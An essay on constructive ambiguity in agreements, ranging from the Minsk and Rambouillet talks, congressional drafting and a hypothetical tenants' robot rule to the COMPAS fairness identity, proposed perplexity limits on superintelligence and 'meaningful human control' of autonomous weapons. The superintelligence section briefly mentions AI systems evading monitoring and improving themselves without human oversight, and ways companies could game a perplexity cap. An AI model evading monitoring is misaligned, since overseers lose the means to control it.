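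Troitskiy, quoted in RealClearWorld's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* (2018), says ambiguity can serve the common good "if practiced consensually", with all sides knowingly accepting a moderately ambiguous deal to avoid escalating their conflict. They should also consider how much ambiguity future leaders and voters will tolerate. Minsk shows how uncertain that judgment is, since Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Agreements can collapse for reasons that have little to do with their wording, but Minsk is no longer an easy example of ambiguity as the basis of a solution.

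A vague text is also easier to defend at home. Constructive ambiguity has been a guiding principle of the talks between Serbia and Kosovo since 2011, according to European Western Balkans' *"Constructive ambiguity" in the dialogue between Serbia and Kosovo* (2023). It lets each government accept a politically difficult agreement by interpreting parts of it creatively. But soon after the two sides reached an agreement at Ohrid in 2023, officials and the public in Belgrade and Pristina had different ideas of what it obliged them to do next. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof sees a similar attraction in "meaningful human control", a phrase that governments with very different views on autonomous weapons have endorsed.

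A post on the philosophy blog digressionsimpressions defends ambiguity mainly on the grounds that delay can do harm. If a peace treaty will save many lives, signing a vague one now may be better than waiting a year for a clear one. The post also denies that vague treaties usually depend on somebody being fooled. Experienced diplomats know what an ambiguous clause is for, and they often provide for a tribunal or a mediator to deal with the consequences. For example, European leaders agree on a treaty, and years later a European court decides what its terms mean. The post accepts that ambiguity can cause conflict later if nobody has the job of making the terms precise.

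Sometimes the parties also hope that the question will stop mattering. The post quotes Hu and Pym, who studied the wording of "One China" texts in 2019 and concluded that ambiguity can leave major issues unresolved for long periods. In the apartment building, if the tenants adopt the rule on undue risk this week, deliveries can start on Monday. By the time anyone asks about half past three, the school may have changed its hours, or the manufacturer may have brought out a robot that uses the service lift. The parent and the manager would then still read "undue" differently, but they would have nothing to quarrel about. The number of children could equally have doubled by then, which would make the disagreement matter more.

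### The objection that the stronger side will choose the reading

Critics of constructive ambiguity reply that the more powerful party will settle a vague clause in its own favour. Palestinian critics said this of the 1993 Oslo accords. Pehar takes the objection seriously and gives a detailed example, the talks on Kosovo at Rambouillet, near Paris, in early 1999.

American mediators wanted Serbian and Kosovo-Albanian delegations to sign an interim settlement. The first draft did not mention a referendum. When the Albanians asked for one, the mediators added a clause about a final settlement based on "the will of the people". By Pehar's account, they then assured the Albanians, probably only by word of mouth, that this meant a vote on independence. The written text did not promise such a vote, so the mediators could tell worried European governments that they hadn't taken sides. The draft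 also gave the final say on interpreting the agreement to the head of an international mission, whom the Serbian side already regarded as an enemy. The Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, called the draft a fraud and refused it. NATO began its air strikes in March.

The clause was ambiguous enough for the Albanians, who had private assurances about what it meant. It could not win over the Serbian government, which expected someone hostile to decide the meaning and so judged the text by the reading it liked least.

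Pehar nevertheless thinks it is a mistake to see ambiguity as essentially a tool of power. Using it that way works only if the other party fails to recognise the ambiguity or respond to it sensibly, and a weak party can sometimes use it against a strong one. He believes that people interpret a clause differently because they hold different beliefs, often about conflicting principles such as self-determination and stability, so they can settle its meaning only by developing shared beliefs. He calls an ambiguity "nothing but a start of a dialogue". He doubts that legal rules of interpretation could replace this dialogue, because the articles on interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties are themselves open to interpretation. In *What does it mean to negotiate an ambiguous peace agreement?*, Pehar (2010) adds that each side has to interpret the other charitably, and draws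 examples from the bargaining after peace agreements in Bosnia and Northern Ireland.

Pehar's defence of ambiguity is more a recommendation than a finding. The one case he works through at length in 2005 ended in war, and he says we would need his view to improve diplomacy even if history offered no examples of it. He also assumes that the parties should eventually remove the ambiguity, and he values it because it can get them talking, so his defence doesn't cover a clause that both sides sign to avoid the conversation.

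### What congressional drafters say they leave open

Legislators in a settled democracy can leave a term unsettled more easily than the delegates at Rambouillet could, because courts and agencies already exist to interpret what they write. For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) interviewed 137 congressional staff members about how they draft statutes. The interviews took place over five months in 2011 and 2012, and each person answered the same 171 questions. The group was divided about equally between the parties and between the House and the Senate.

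Ninety-nine per cent of them named the need for consensus as a reason why statutes are ambiguous, 93 per cent named the complexity of the issue, 92 per cent lack of time, and 91 per cent the wish to leave a decision to an agency. Sunstein's points about disagreement and limited time are thus familiar to nearly everyone who does this work. But respondents could name several reasons, so the figures don't show how often each one makes a statute ambiguous. They also don't show that a clearer bill would have failed, or that the vague one gained votes.

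The drafters were also selective about what they meant to leave to agencies. Ninety-nine per cent said that drafters intend agencies to fill gaps about implementation details, and 93 per cent said the same of gaps within an agency's area of expertise, but only 28 per cent said it of major policy questions. "We try not to leave major policy questions to an agency," one said, although another admitted that "sometimes you have to punt". A third drafter said that drafters can be less precise where there is more consensus. In that case the drafter is vague because people agree on the aim and trust the agency to pursue it, which is nearly the reverse of constructive ambiguity.

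By this standard, the word "undue" leaves open both a detail and a major question of policy. The tenants could sensibly let an engineer decide the distance at which the robot must start to brake. But most of the drafters would probably say that the meeting should have tried to decide whether a risk to a child counts for more than the independence of someone who can't carry her own shopping.

Even an established interpreter can be replaced. When Gluck and Bressman did their interviews, courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Fifty-eight per cent of the respondents said the doctrine played a role in their drafting. The Supreme Court overruled it in 2024, so judges may now decide the meaning of terms that drafters had expected an agency to settle.

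### Incompletely theorized agreements on AI

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed incompletely theorized agreements as a way for AI researchers to cooperate on policy. They were concerned about a split between people who worked on present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people who worried about much more capable future systems. They thought both groups would have more influence if they acted together. They cited nanotechnology as a warning, because a public quarrel in 2003 between two leading figures, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, left people with a caricature of the field. Their positive example was the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists largely agreed on concrete goals, and their work helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

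Stix and Maas recommend this kind of agreement when the underlying dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is norms for publishing AI research. Some researchers fear that criminals will misuse new methods, or that language models will spread misinformation, while others fear the long-term effects of developing advanced AI in the open. Both groups could support a rule asking researchers to think about misuse before they publish.

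The first of their three warnings is that the agreement may be brittle. Because the parties have set aside their underlying disagreement, they may not know where their practical agreement ends, and a new question can break it. Precise measures carry this risk as much as vague ones do. Agreement on the tenants' waiting rule would weaken if the manufacturer offered a sensor that made the robot as safe among children as a careful courier. The manager would then see no reason to keep the robot outside, but the parent might still object to any risk that the children had not accepted.

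Stix and Maas describe an incompletely theorized agreement as a stopgap. They also worry that by rushing to adopt one policy, the two groups could cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer another. They admit that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent and the deeper dispute is intractable, and that others might contest both assumptions.

The remaining warning is about agreements that never lead to a policy. Stix and Maas contrast a certification scheme that names its safety tests with the statement that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". If the two groups agree only on a statement like that, they give up the chance to discuss their differences openly and get no concrete policy in return, which Stix and Maas call a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario". They therefore want such agreements to stay close to "concrete and clearly actionable policy goals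 or outputs". The tenants' rule is slightly less vague than their example, since it forbids the robot to charge at people in corridors. But the tenants had neither discussed their disagreement about the lobby nor decided what the robot should do there.

### Vague principles or concrete measures

Much of this case favours concrete measures that people support for different reasons. Sunstein advises moving towards particulars, and Stix and Maas want policies that somebody can carry out. The tenants could follow this advice by setting "undue" aside and adopting the ten-minute wait. Anyone who cites Sunstein to defend a principle such as "avoid harm" has to rely on what he says about constitutions, but constitutions normally come with courts that spend decades working out what their phrases require.

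Defenders of vague principles can reasonably reply that moving to particulars helps only if people can find something there to agree on. No injury limit was acceptable to both the 30 strictest and the 25 most lenient of the building's 100 people, and keeping quiet about their reasons would not have changed that. Unless someone offers them something extra in return for agreeing, they can have only a vague rule or no rule. Without a rule there may be no robot, and the people who cannot carry their shopping would lose the most.

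A vague rule also lets people decide cases one at a time. Suppose all 100 adopt the rule on undue risk and elect the parent, the manager and the tenant with the bad hip to apply it. In the first week the three order the robot to wait outside when school ends. A month later they allow it to cross the courtyard at walking pace, with the parent voting against. The lobby is still undecided, and she can argue that case on its merits. A numerical limit on risk would have settled every trip at once, leaving the losing side much less hope of a better result later. After a year the building might have a dozen rulings that everyone can accept and still no definition of "undue". People would have moved from agreeing on a principle to agreeing on results, much as Sunstein describes happening under a constitution.

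This argument defends a vague rule only if everyone accepts its interpreters, hard cases arrive slowly enough for them to consider, and an early mistake would be tolerable. Under those conditions the tenants could reasonably prefer their rule to a number. But the three interpreters cannot put off choosing a number forever if the robot's insurer insists on one. The 30 and the 25 would then still have no limit in common, unless a year of safe deliveries or an offer like the owner's subsidy had changed what some of them would accept.

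## The case for bringing the disagreement out

The tenants' robot will impose a specific level of risk on the people in the building even if the tenants never agree on one. The engineer who sets it up has to choose a top speed and a braking distance, which make an injury more or less likely. If the tenants keep a vague rule, the engineer decides how much risk to accept, and most of them may not notice. Critics of constructive ambiguity conclude that a group can be better off losing its consensus if its members agreed only on the wording of a rule.

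### What a vote for a sentence authorises

Suppose the engineer's settings give each person a yearly injury risk of 1 in 10,000. The parent objects, and the manager replies that she voted for the rule like everybody else. But 75 of the 100 people would have rejected that limit if they had seen it. In the notation used earlier, a vote for the sentence shows at most that R ∩ Aᵢ is not empty, meaning that the voter accepts some reading of the sentence, which may not be the one the engineer picked. A limit of 1 in a million would give the 25 most lenient people the same complaint, because they voted for the sentence too and would get a robot too slow and expensive to help them.

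The court in Raffles v. Wichelhaus took a similar view when it refused to hold either cotton trader to the other's ship.

People can also consent to a procedure, which limits the argument from consent. A member of Congress who votes for a vague statute knows that courts and agencies will interpret it, so she has some reason to accept an interpretation she dislikes. The Egyptian and Israeli negotiators of 1973 knew that their ceasefire clause had two readings, so neither could fairly complain later that the other had read it differently. The argument is much stronger for the tenants, who didn't know that their readings differed and appointed nobody to choose between them.

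The parent can hardly accept or reject a limit she has never seen, though the manager might say that people who keep using the lobby have accepted the robot's settings. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treats dissent as the form of feedback particular to modern democracies, a sign that a law should be amended or repealed. Dobbe and colleagues borrow this idea and want the developers of AI systems to make room for dissent in the same way. To dissent, people need a specification to object to. The parent finds nothing to object to in "no undue risk", but she would have come to the next meeting if the principle had said "1 in 10,000".

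### Who fills the gap

The engineer in the apartment building never asked for authority over how much risk a child should bear. In *'Explaining' machine learning reveals policy challenges* (*Science*, 2020), the economist Diane Coyle and the computer scientist Adrian Weller discuss demands that organisations explain the decisions of their machine learning systems. They argue that some of the hardest difficulties are not technical, and raise questions about the organisations' accountability.

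Coyle takes this further in a later Brookings essay, *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. She writes that governments often leave a policy's aim unstated because the policy began as a compromise between people with different goals. This lets them settle a conflict without answering hard questions about exactly what they want. But designers have to give a machine learning system a precise objective, so someone has to state the aim that the politicians avoided stating. Explaining the finished system to the public doesn't settle whether that aim was right.

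Her main example is the algorithm that produced British school grades when the pandemic stopped the exams. Teachers submitted a likely grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each class. The algorithm gave most weight to matching each school's grades from earlier years, so an outstanding pupil at a school with a poor record could get a lower grade because of earlier pupils' results. It lowered many thousands of grades, particularly at state schools in low-income areas. It left out small classes because they had too little data, so affluent private schools with small classes avoided the downgrading. After a few days of uproar, the government dropped the results and gave everyone the grades their teachers had predicted.

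The grading system was meant to prevent grade inflation, and nobody intended it to increase inequality, but the government hadn't publicly stated its aim beforehand. Everyone could support fair grades while disagreeing about what "fair" meant. Some people thought this year's grades should be worth as much as last year's, and others thought each pupil should get the grade she deserved. The designers had to favour one of these meanings, and pupils learned which one when they got their results.

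Coyle slightly overstates her case when she writes that automating a decision requires an objective. The supporters of the emergency loan scheme in her example can't agree whether it should save jobs or maximise repayments, but they could still write criteria for it, such as lending to any solvent firm with fewer than fifty employees. An ordinary program could apply those criteria without anyone stating an ultimate aim. The difficulty she describes arises when a system has to find its own way of choosing among applicants, because its designers must then specify what counts as a good choice.

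Vague principles for AI leave the same kind of gap. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt noted that at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, which seemed to converge on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. He thought the resemblance was misleading. Doctors can work from broad principles because they share the aim of promoting patients' health and have long-standing professional norms, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and courts and professional bodies that hold them to account. AI developers did not have these to the same degree. He concluded that it was too early to celebrate a consensus on principles that "hide deep political and normative disagreement".

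Two years later, Dobbe and colleagues found that the gap remained. Governments had signed the OECD's principles on AI, which favour AI that is "innovative and trustworthy". The European Commission had proposed to turn such principles into requirements through technical standards, but Dobbe and colleagues thought it unclear how standards could reconcile the needs of different users. The European Union adopted a version of the Commission's proposal as the AI Act in 2024. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards committees, so their little-known members now make some of the choices that the principles left open.

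Dobbe and colleagues also describe how engineers can settle a disagreement without meaning to. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where a standard exists and the system has to learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where people have no agreed standard. An engineer who mistakes indeterminacy for uncertainty will treat the tenants' conflicting answers as noisy measurements of one true limit. She might survey all 100 people, average their answers and enter the result. Averaging is itself a rule for settling conflicts, even if it looks neutral, and the tenants never adopted it. It also gives no special weight to the parent's view that a child should not bear a risk for someone else's convenience.

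Writing a precise rule also gives somebody power. Whoever drafts the first version of the injury limit decides what everyone else has to argue against, and people who are good with numbers will have an advantage at the meeting. Publishing the draft at least lets the others see the choice and reject it before it binds them.

### Finding out before anyone is hurt

The parent and the manager lose an evening if they discover at a meeting that they disagree about the lobby. If they discover it because the robot has knocked a child down, the child is injured and the disagreement is harder to settle. The manager may now be liable, so he needs his reading to have been the rule all along, and the parent wants somebody to admit fault. They could have agreed on a ten-minute wait before the accident, but a compromise about waiting times will not settle who was to blame for it.

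The British grades show how easy it can be to discover a disagreement early. Coyle thinks statisticians might have warned the government of the consequences if it had stated its aim in advance. Anyone who knew the plan could have seen, before any grades were issued, that holding each school to its past results conflicted with treating each pupil on her merits. By results day, universities had already made offers that depended on those grades.

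However, a group that looks for disagreements in advance will also find some that would never have mattered. The tenants, for example, could spend an evening debating what the robot should do in a flood. Whether early discovery is worthwhile overall depends on how likely the disputed case is, how bad a wrong decision would be, and how often the machine would repeat it.

### A conflict inside the word "fair"

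People who write a precise rule sometimes discover that no rule can do everything they expected of it. Researchers discovered this about fairness after a dispute over whether COMPAS was fair. American courts used COMPAS, a commercial tool, to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had rated black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

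Three measures are enough to show the difficulty. A tool's precision is the share of people it flags as high risk who go on to reoffend. Its miss rate is the share of reoffenders it fails to flag. Its false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. It seems reasonable to want each measure to be the same for both groups.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out an identity that connects the three. Suppose a group has N members and a proportion p of them reoffend, which is the group's base rate. With a miss rate of m, the tool correctly flags (1 − m)pN people. If its precision is v, these people make up a share v of everyone it flags, so the number it flags wrongly is (1 − m)pN × (1 − v)/v. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, f:

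f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

The only quantities on the right are the base rate, the precision and the miss rate. If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never catches a reoffender. Take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, and a tool with a precision of 70 per cent and a miss rate of 30 per cent in both:

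| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 300 |
| People it flags who do not reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

People who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. A designer could lower that group's false positive rate to 13 per cent by flagging fewer people, but if precision stayed at 70 per cent, the tool would miss 70 per cent of the group's reoffenders. The designer could instead let the other group's false positive rate rise to 30 per cent, but the tool would then wrongly flag 210 people in that group instead of 90, and only half of its high-risk ratings there would be correct.

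Better programming can reduce the tool's errors, but it can't make all three measures equal as long as some errors remain and the base rates differ. Even the base rates are open to argument, because courts usually learn of a new offence through an arrest, and police may arrest people in one group more readily.

This conflict between criteria becomes a conflict between people only if they rank the criteria differently. If a judge and a defence lawyer both care most about not detaining people who would have stayed out of trouble, they can agree to give up equal miss rates. People who rank the criteria differently may still have overlapping acceptance sets. Suppose the tool missed half the reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate. The false positive rate there would fall to about 21 per cent, less than nine points above the other group's. A lawyer who can tolerate a gap of ten points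 in false positives and a judge who can tolerate a gap of twenty points in misses could both accept that.

Coyle's Brookings essay describes a similar choice about bail. One model she cites suggests that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could cut the American prison population by 40 per cent without increasing reoffending. But the algorithm might also deny bail to a higher proportion of people from minority groups. Some scholars welcome seeing such trade-offs exposed, because a legislature could then require the algorithm to grant bail to equal proportions of each group, and the algorithm would still do better than human judges. The tool in the table also fails this further criterion of equal proportions, since it flags half of one group and 30 per cent of the other.

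The derivation gives critics of vague wording one of their best examples. A legislature could unanimously pass a bill requiring a risk tool to be "fair" without saying how, while each member promised voters a different kind of equality. The derivation shows that they can't have every kind at once, and members who know this can at least stop promising all of them.

### A yardstick for limiting superintelligence

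AI companies are now arguing over how to make a shared safety principle measurable. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

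Almost anyone can agree that people should remain in control. In an interview on 18 November, Altman said that he and Brockman both thought handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*. AI companies also made a broad commitment under an agreement known as the White House Accords, promising to establish standards and best practices that would make their systems safer, without specifying which standards. Altman cites this commitment in a post quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

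Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for comparing companies' models by their perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at each of N places, its loss is −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always spread its probability evenly over four tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 4.

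Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and wrote that he was "eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing", but he objected to using perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model is trained on tasks such as solving problems and writing code, using feedback on the results.

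A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening its model. He worries that companies under a limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. He would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

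Other readers found that the measure was also ambiguous. The same sentence can yield different numbers of tokens in different companies' models, as Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would make them look closer to the limit than they are. Measuring loss per character would remove this problem.

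*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how to cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, since it assigns some of the actual tokens zero probability, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but "gaming the measure" is also a vague term, because it would be harder to say whether a company was cheating if it changed how it divides text into tokens or trained its model on some goal other than predicting the next token.

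We can find out whether the companies disagree about the goal or only about how to measure progress towards it by setting perplexity aside and asking which particular models a limit should stop. Kaplan objects to a limit that stops GPT-4.5 and lets the more capable o3 through. Pachocki seems to have no reason to want that either. According to Larsen and colleagues, he had already listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness of his proposal and asked for "other measurements" as well. The two men seem to disagree only about the measure in this case, and both might accept a limit that combined perplexity with some of Kaplan's measures.

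Their reasons for wanting limits are less alike. Altman and Brockman would keep a limit even if researchers learned to build "perfectly aligned AI", meaning AI whose goals fully match what people want. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, which is that something vastly beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control". Kaplan cites "our uncertainties about alignment", and he wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build more capable successors unsupervised. If researchers resolved those uncertainties, his stated reason for a limit would no longer apply, though he might have others.

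The difference could matter sooner than that. A company's models could do nearly all its research while their perplexity stays above the limit. A rule based on perplexity alone would let the company continue, but Kaplan's measure of how much AI speeds up research is meant to detect this situation. He may want that measure partly because he is worried about a different event.

So far, most of the open dispute is about which measure to use. The companies may also disagree about the goal, but the texts are loose enough that nobody has had to face that yet. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. A draft that answered those questions would show whether the companies want the same thing. In less than two weeks, even the incomplete proposal led both companies to publish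 figures that they would normally keep from competitors. Before any company had relied on the limit, Kaplan also identified models that it would misclassify.

### Whether exposure hardens positions

Many people would rather not have this kind of clarity. Coyle warns that compromises "work by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions". People who can agree on sentencing guidelines, as Sunstein's commissioners did, may no longer be able to work together if they have to declare an ultimate aim. People may also be embarrassed to give up a position they have defended in public. Coyle thinks more openness about objectives might eventually be healthy for democracies, but she calls it naive to expect it to resolve political conflicts where people distrust the police or the welfare office. She would restore trust in those institutions first.

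Critics of ambiguity can accept much of this, because they don't need everyone to declare an ultimate aim. The parent and the manager can find out that they disagree about half past three without discussing what a child's safety is worth. A mediator could also ask each of the 100 people privately which injury limits they would accept, and announce only whether any limit suits everybody. Nobody would have to defend a number in front of the neighbours, though people could still bluff by exaggerating their objections.

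Joint action also doesn't always depend on vague wording. Larsen and colleagues think that a perplexity limit would be incomplete and open to gaming, and that companies would keep finding better training methods and save them for when the limit ends. They would still like companies to adopt it, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would slow progress for a while and give everyone a definite standard to amend. The benefit might be modest. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that publicly downloadable reasoning models whose perplexity stays the same gain capability about half as fast as the best such models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. A company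 that disliked the cap could still accept it temporarily, knowing exactly what it had agreed to.

Some useful agreements would still fail if everyone saw what they required. The critics' case is weakest for an urgent peace treaty, where more people die if it is delayed. The tenants, by contrast, can postpone the robot's first delivery by a week while they talk about the lobby. If they find no limit that everyone accepts, the tenant with the bad hip may lose a service she needs. That is a real loss, and the critics can reply only that the vague rule would have given her the service by exposing her neighbours to a risk that most of them would have refused.

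## The case for settling a minimum and leaving the rest open

The tenants could take a middle course between a rule that leaves everything open and a number that some of them reject. They could agree that the robot's yearly risk to any one person must never exceed 1 in 100,000, and argue about the exact limit later. People who favour this approach would write down a minimum that every reading of the principle must respect and leave the rest vague. Governments have come close to trying this in their talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Since 2014, much of the argument has been about whether such weapons must stay under "meaningful human control".

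### One phrase and three kinds of control

The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 policy paper on Britain's unmanned weapons by the campaign group Article 36, which already used it in two ways. The group urged the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, which would be a standard for using weapons. It also urged the government not to develop systems that could attack without such control, which would be a test for which weapons to ban. Article 36 used the phrase again in a briefing paper for a 2014 meeting of experts in Geneva, and it caught on.

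*A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) describes three things a government might mean by that phrase. Suppose a drone is searching for military trucks. One government might require a trained person to approve the strike on each truck. Another might let the drone attack by itself as long as somebody is watching and can veto the strike. A third might think people exercised enough control when they programmed the drone to recognise a military truck. If the enemy jams the radio link, a government that requires approval or the ability to veto has to call off the attack, while one that relies on the programming can let it continue.

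Many governments knew that they were endorsing different things. The Czech Republic said at a 2015 meeting that the challenging part was establishing what the phrase would entail, and several other states called it too vague and subjective to be much use. In this respect the phrase resembles the 1973 ceasefire clause between Egypt and Israel more than the tenants' rule.

Crootof thinks the extremes are clear enough. A well-informed person who monitors and approves everything a weapon does controls it, while a poorly trained person who pushes a button whenever a red light comes on is only a rubber stamp. But a government that counts programming a weapon as controlling it could accept even the second arrangement.

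Several groups tried to define "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on these weapons, wanted a commander to have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a way to stop the attack quickly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked for informed decisions, sufficient information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and properly trained operators. Crootof expects that governments who adopted the think tank's version would argue about "informed", "sufficient" and "properly" instead of "meaningful". They would still have to decide whose control counts, since the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the officer who orders an attack and the soldier who carries it out each control something different.

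### Crootof's floor

Crootof would keep the phrase, partly because it is vague. International law depends on the consent of states, and she thinks it is often easier to get them to accept a vague principle first and work out its meaning later. States agreed that everyone has a right to life, for example, although they disagree about abortion and capital punishment. She also thinks vague terms suit new technology because they can rule out the worst developments at once and let lawyers adapt the rule to weapons not yet invented.

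Her precedents are two old rules against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Both rules forbid some weapons outright and leave room for honest disagreement about others. When campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already illegal because they were indiscriminate, the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not. The example also shows that a vague standard may not be enough to ban a disputed weapon. The campaigners eventually got their ban from a separate treaty, signed in 1997, that named anti-personnel mines, and the United States has never joined it.

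Crootof's remedy is an interpretive floor, a minimum that every permitted reading of a vague term must meet. She takes this floor from international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought. Under that law, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and must take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. She would reject any definition of meaningful human control that puts soldiers and civilians at greater risk to increase human control.

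The robot arms control committee's definition fails her test. Suppose a commander can attack a target with a precision-guided missile or a piloted bomber. The pilot can see the target area and turn back, whereas the missile may be impossible to recall. But the missile may be more accurate, so it could kill fewer civilians, and it doesn't endanger a pilot. A rule that required a way to stop every attack would push the commander towards the bomber. It would also outlaw many weapons that armies have used for centuries, such as catapults, because a stone can't be recalled after launch.

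Her minimum therefore does more to exclude strict readings than lenient ones. A government that treats programming as control can meet it, provided the weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians well enough. The minimum offers nothing to people who think a machine should never decide to kill anybody, however accurately it aims. It also doesn't guarantee that someone will answer for a mistake. Crootof points out that a commander could make an informed decision to use a well-tested weapon, and it could still hit civilians without anyone having acted wilfully. A war crime conviction requires wilful action.

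Other scholars would let the required degree of human control vary with the mission. Their five-level scale, adapted from one by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, runs from a human who selects the target and starts the attack to a program that does both by itself. By default, a program could suggest targets, but a human would have to choose one. Governments could then agree on exceptions, such as letting a human merely supervise a system that shoots down incoming shells. To justify an exception, they would have to show that a person can still prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, bears responsibility for the attack, and makes the moral decision to take a life.

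This proposal turns Crootof's three readings into steps on one scale, so governments could use different readings for different weapons. Its weakness is the strict default rule. A government that relies on programming has little reason to accept a rule it could escape only with everyone else's consent.

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion piece in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Holland Michel (2026) thinks the phrase has failed. He calls "meaningful" too vague to be of practical use and blames it for much of the deadlock. When he wrote in April 2026, some people still took the phrase to mean a hand on the trigger, while others thought an engineer could exercise control by writing the targeting code. He also objects that a user could have every means of intervening and never pay attention. He would replace "meaningful" with "mindful", which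 would require the user to be present, conscious and undistracted. For instance, the weapon's interface might make the user check other sources for signs of nearby civilians before approving an attack.

"Mindful" also has borderline cases, since attention comes in degrees. The larger problem is that the word excludes the view that programming alone provides enough control, so governments that hold this view would have to change their policy as well as their wording. Holland Michel writes that nobody can rush a mindful act, but an air-defence crew may have only seconds before a missile arrives.

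### The wording in Geneva

Governments discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (the GGE on LAWS) tried to agree on the elements of a possible instrument. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly revised a draft during the talks.

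The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the weapons comply with international law, especially humanitarian law. It does not use the word "meaningful". It then lists measures that states should take, "inter alia", to provide this judgement and control. They should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should also ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission without a human, and that somebody can switch it off in time or it can disable itself. The draft thus came close to Crootof's scheme, with existing law as the minimum, some definite measures added, and a vague phrase for everything else.

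More countries came to support negotiating from this work. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and that more than 70 supported the work a year later.

The group's last session opened on 31 August 2026, and delegates soon disagreed about the word order in "human judgement and control". "Human" may describe both nouns or only the first. The chair suggested "control and human judgement", which makes it easier to read the control as something other than human. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, shows how much the order mattered to delegates.

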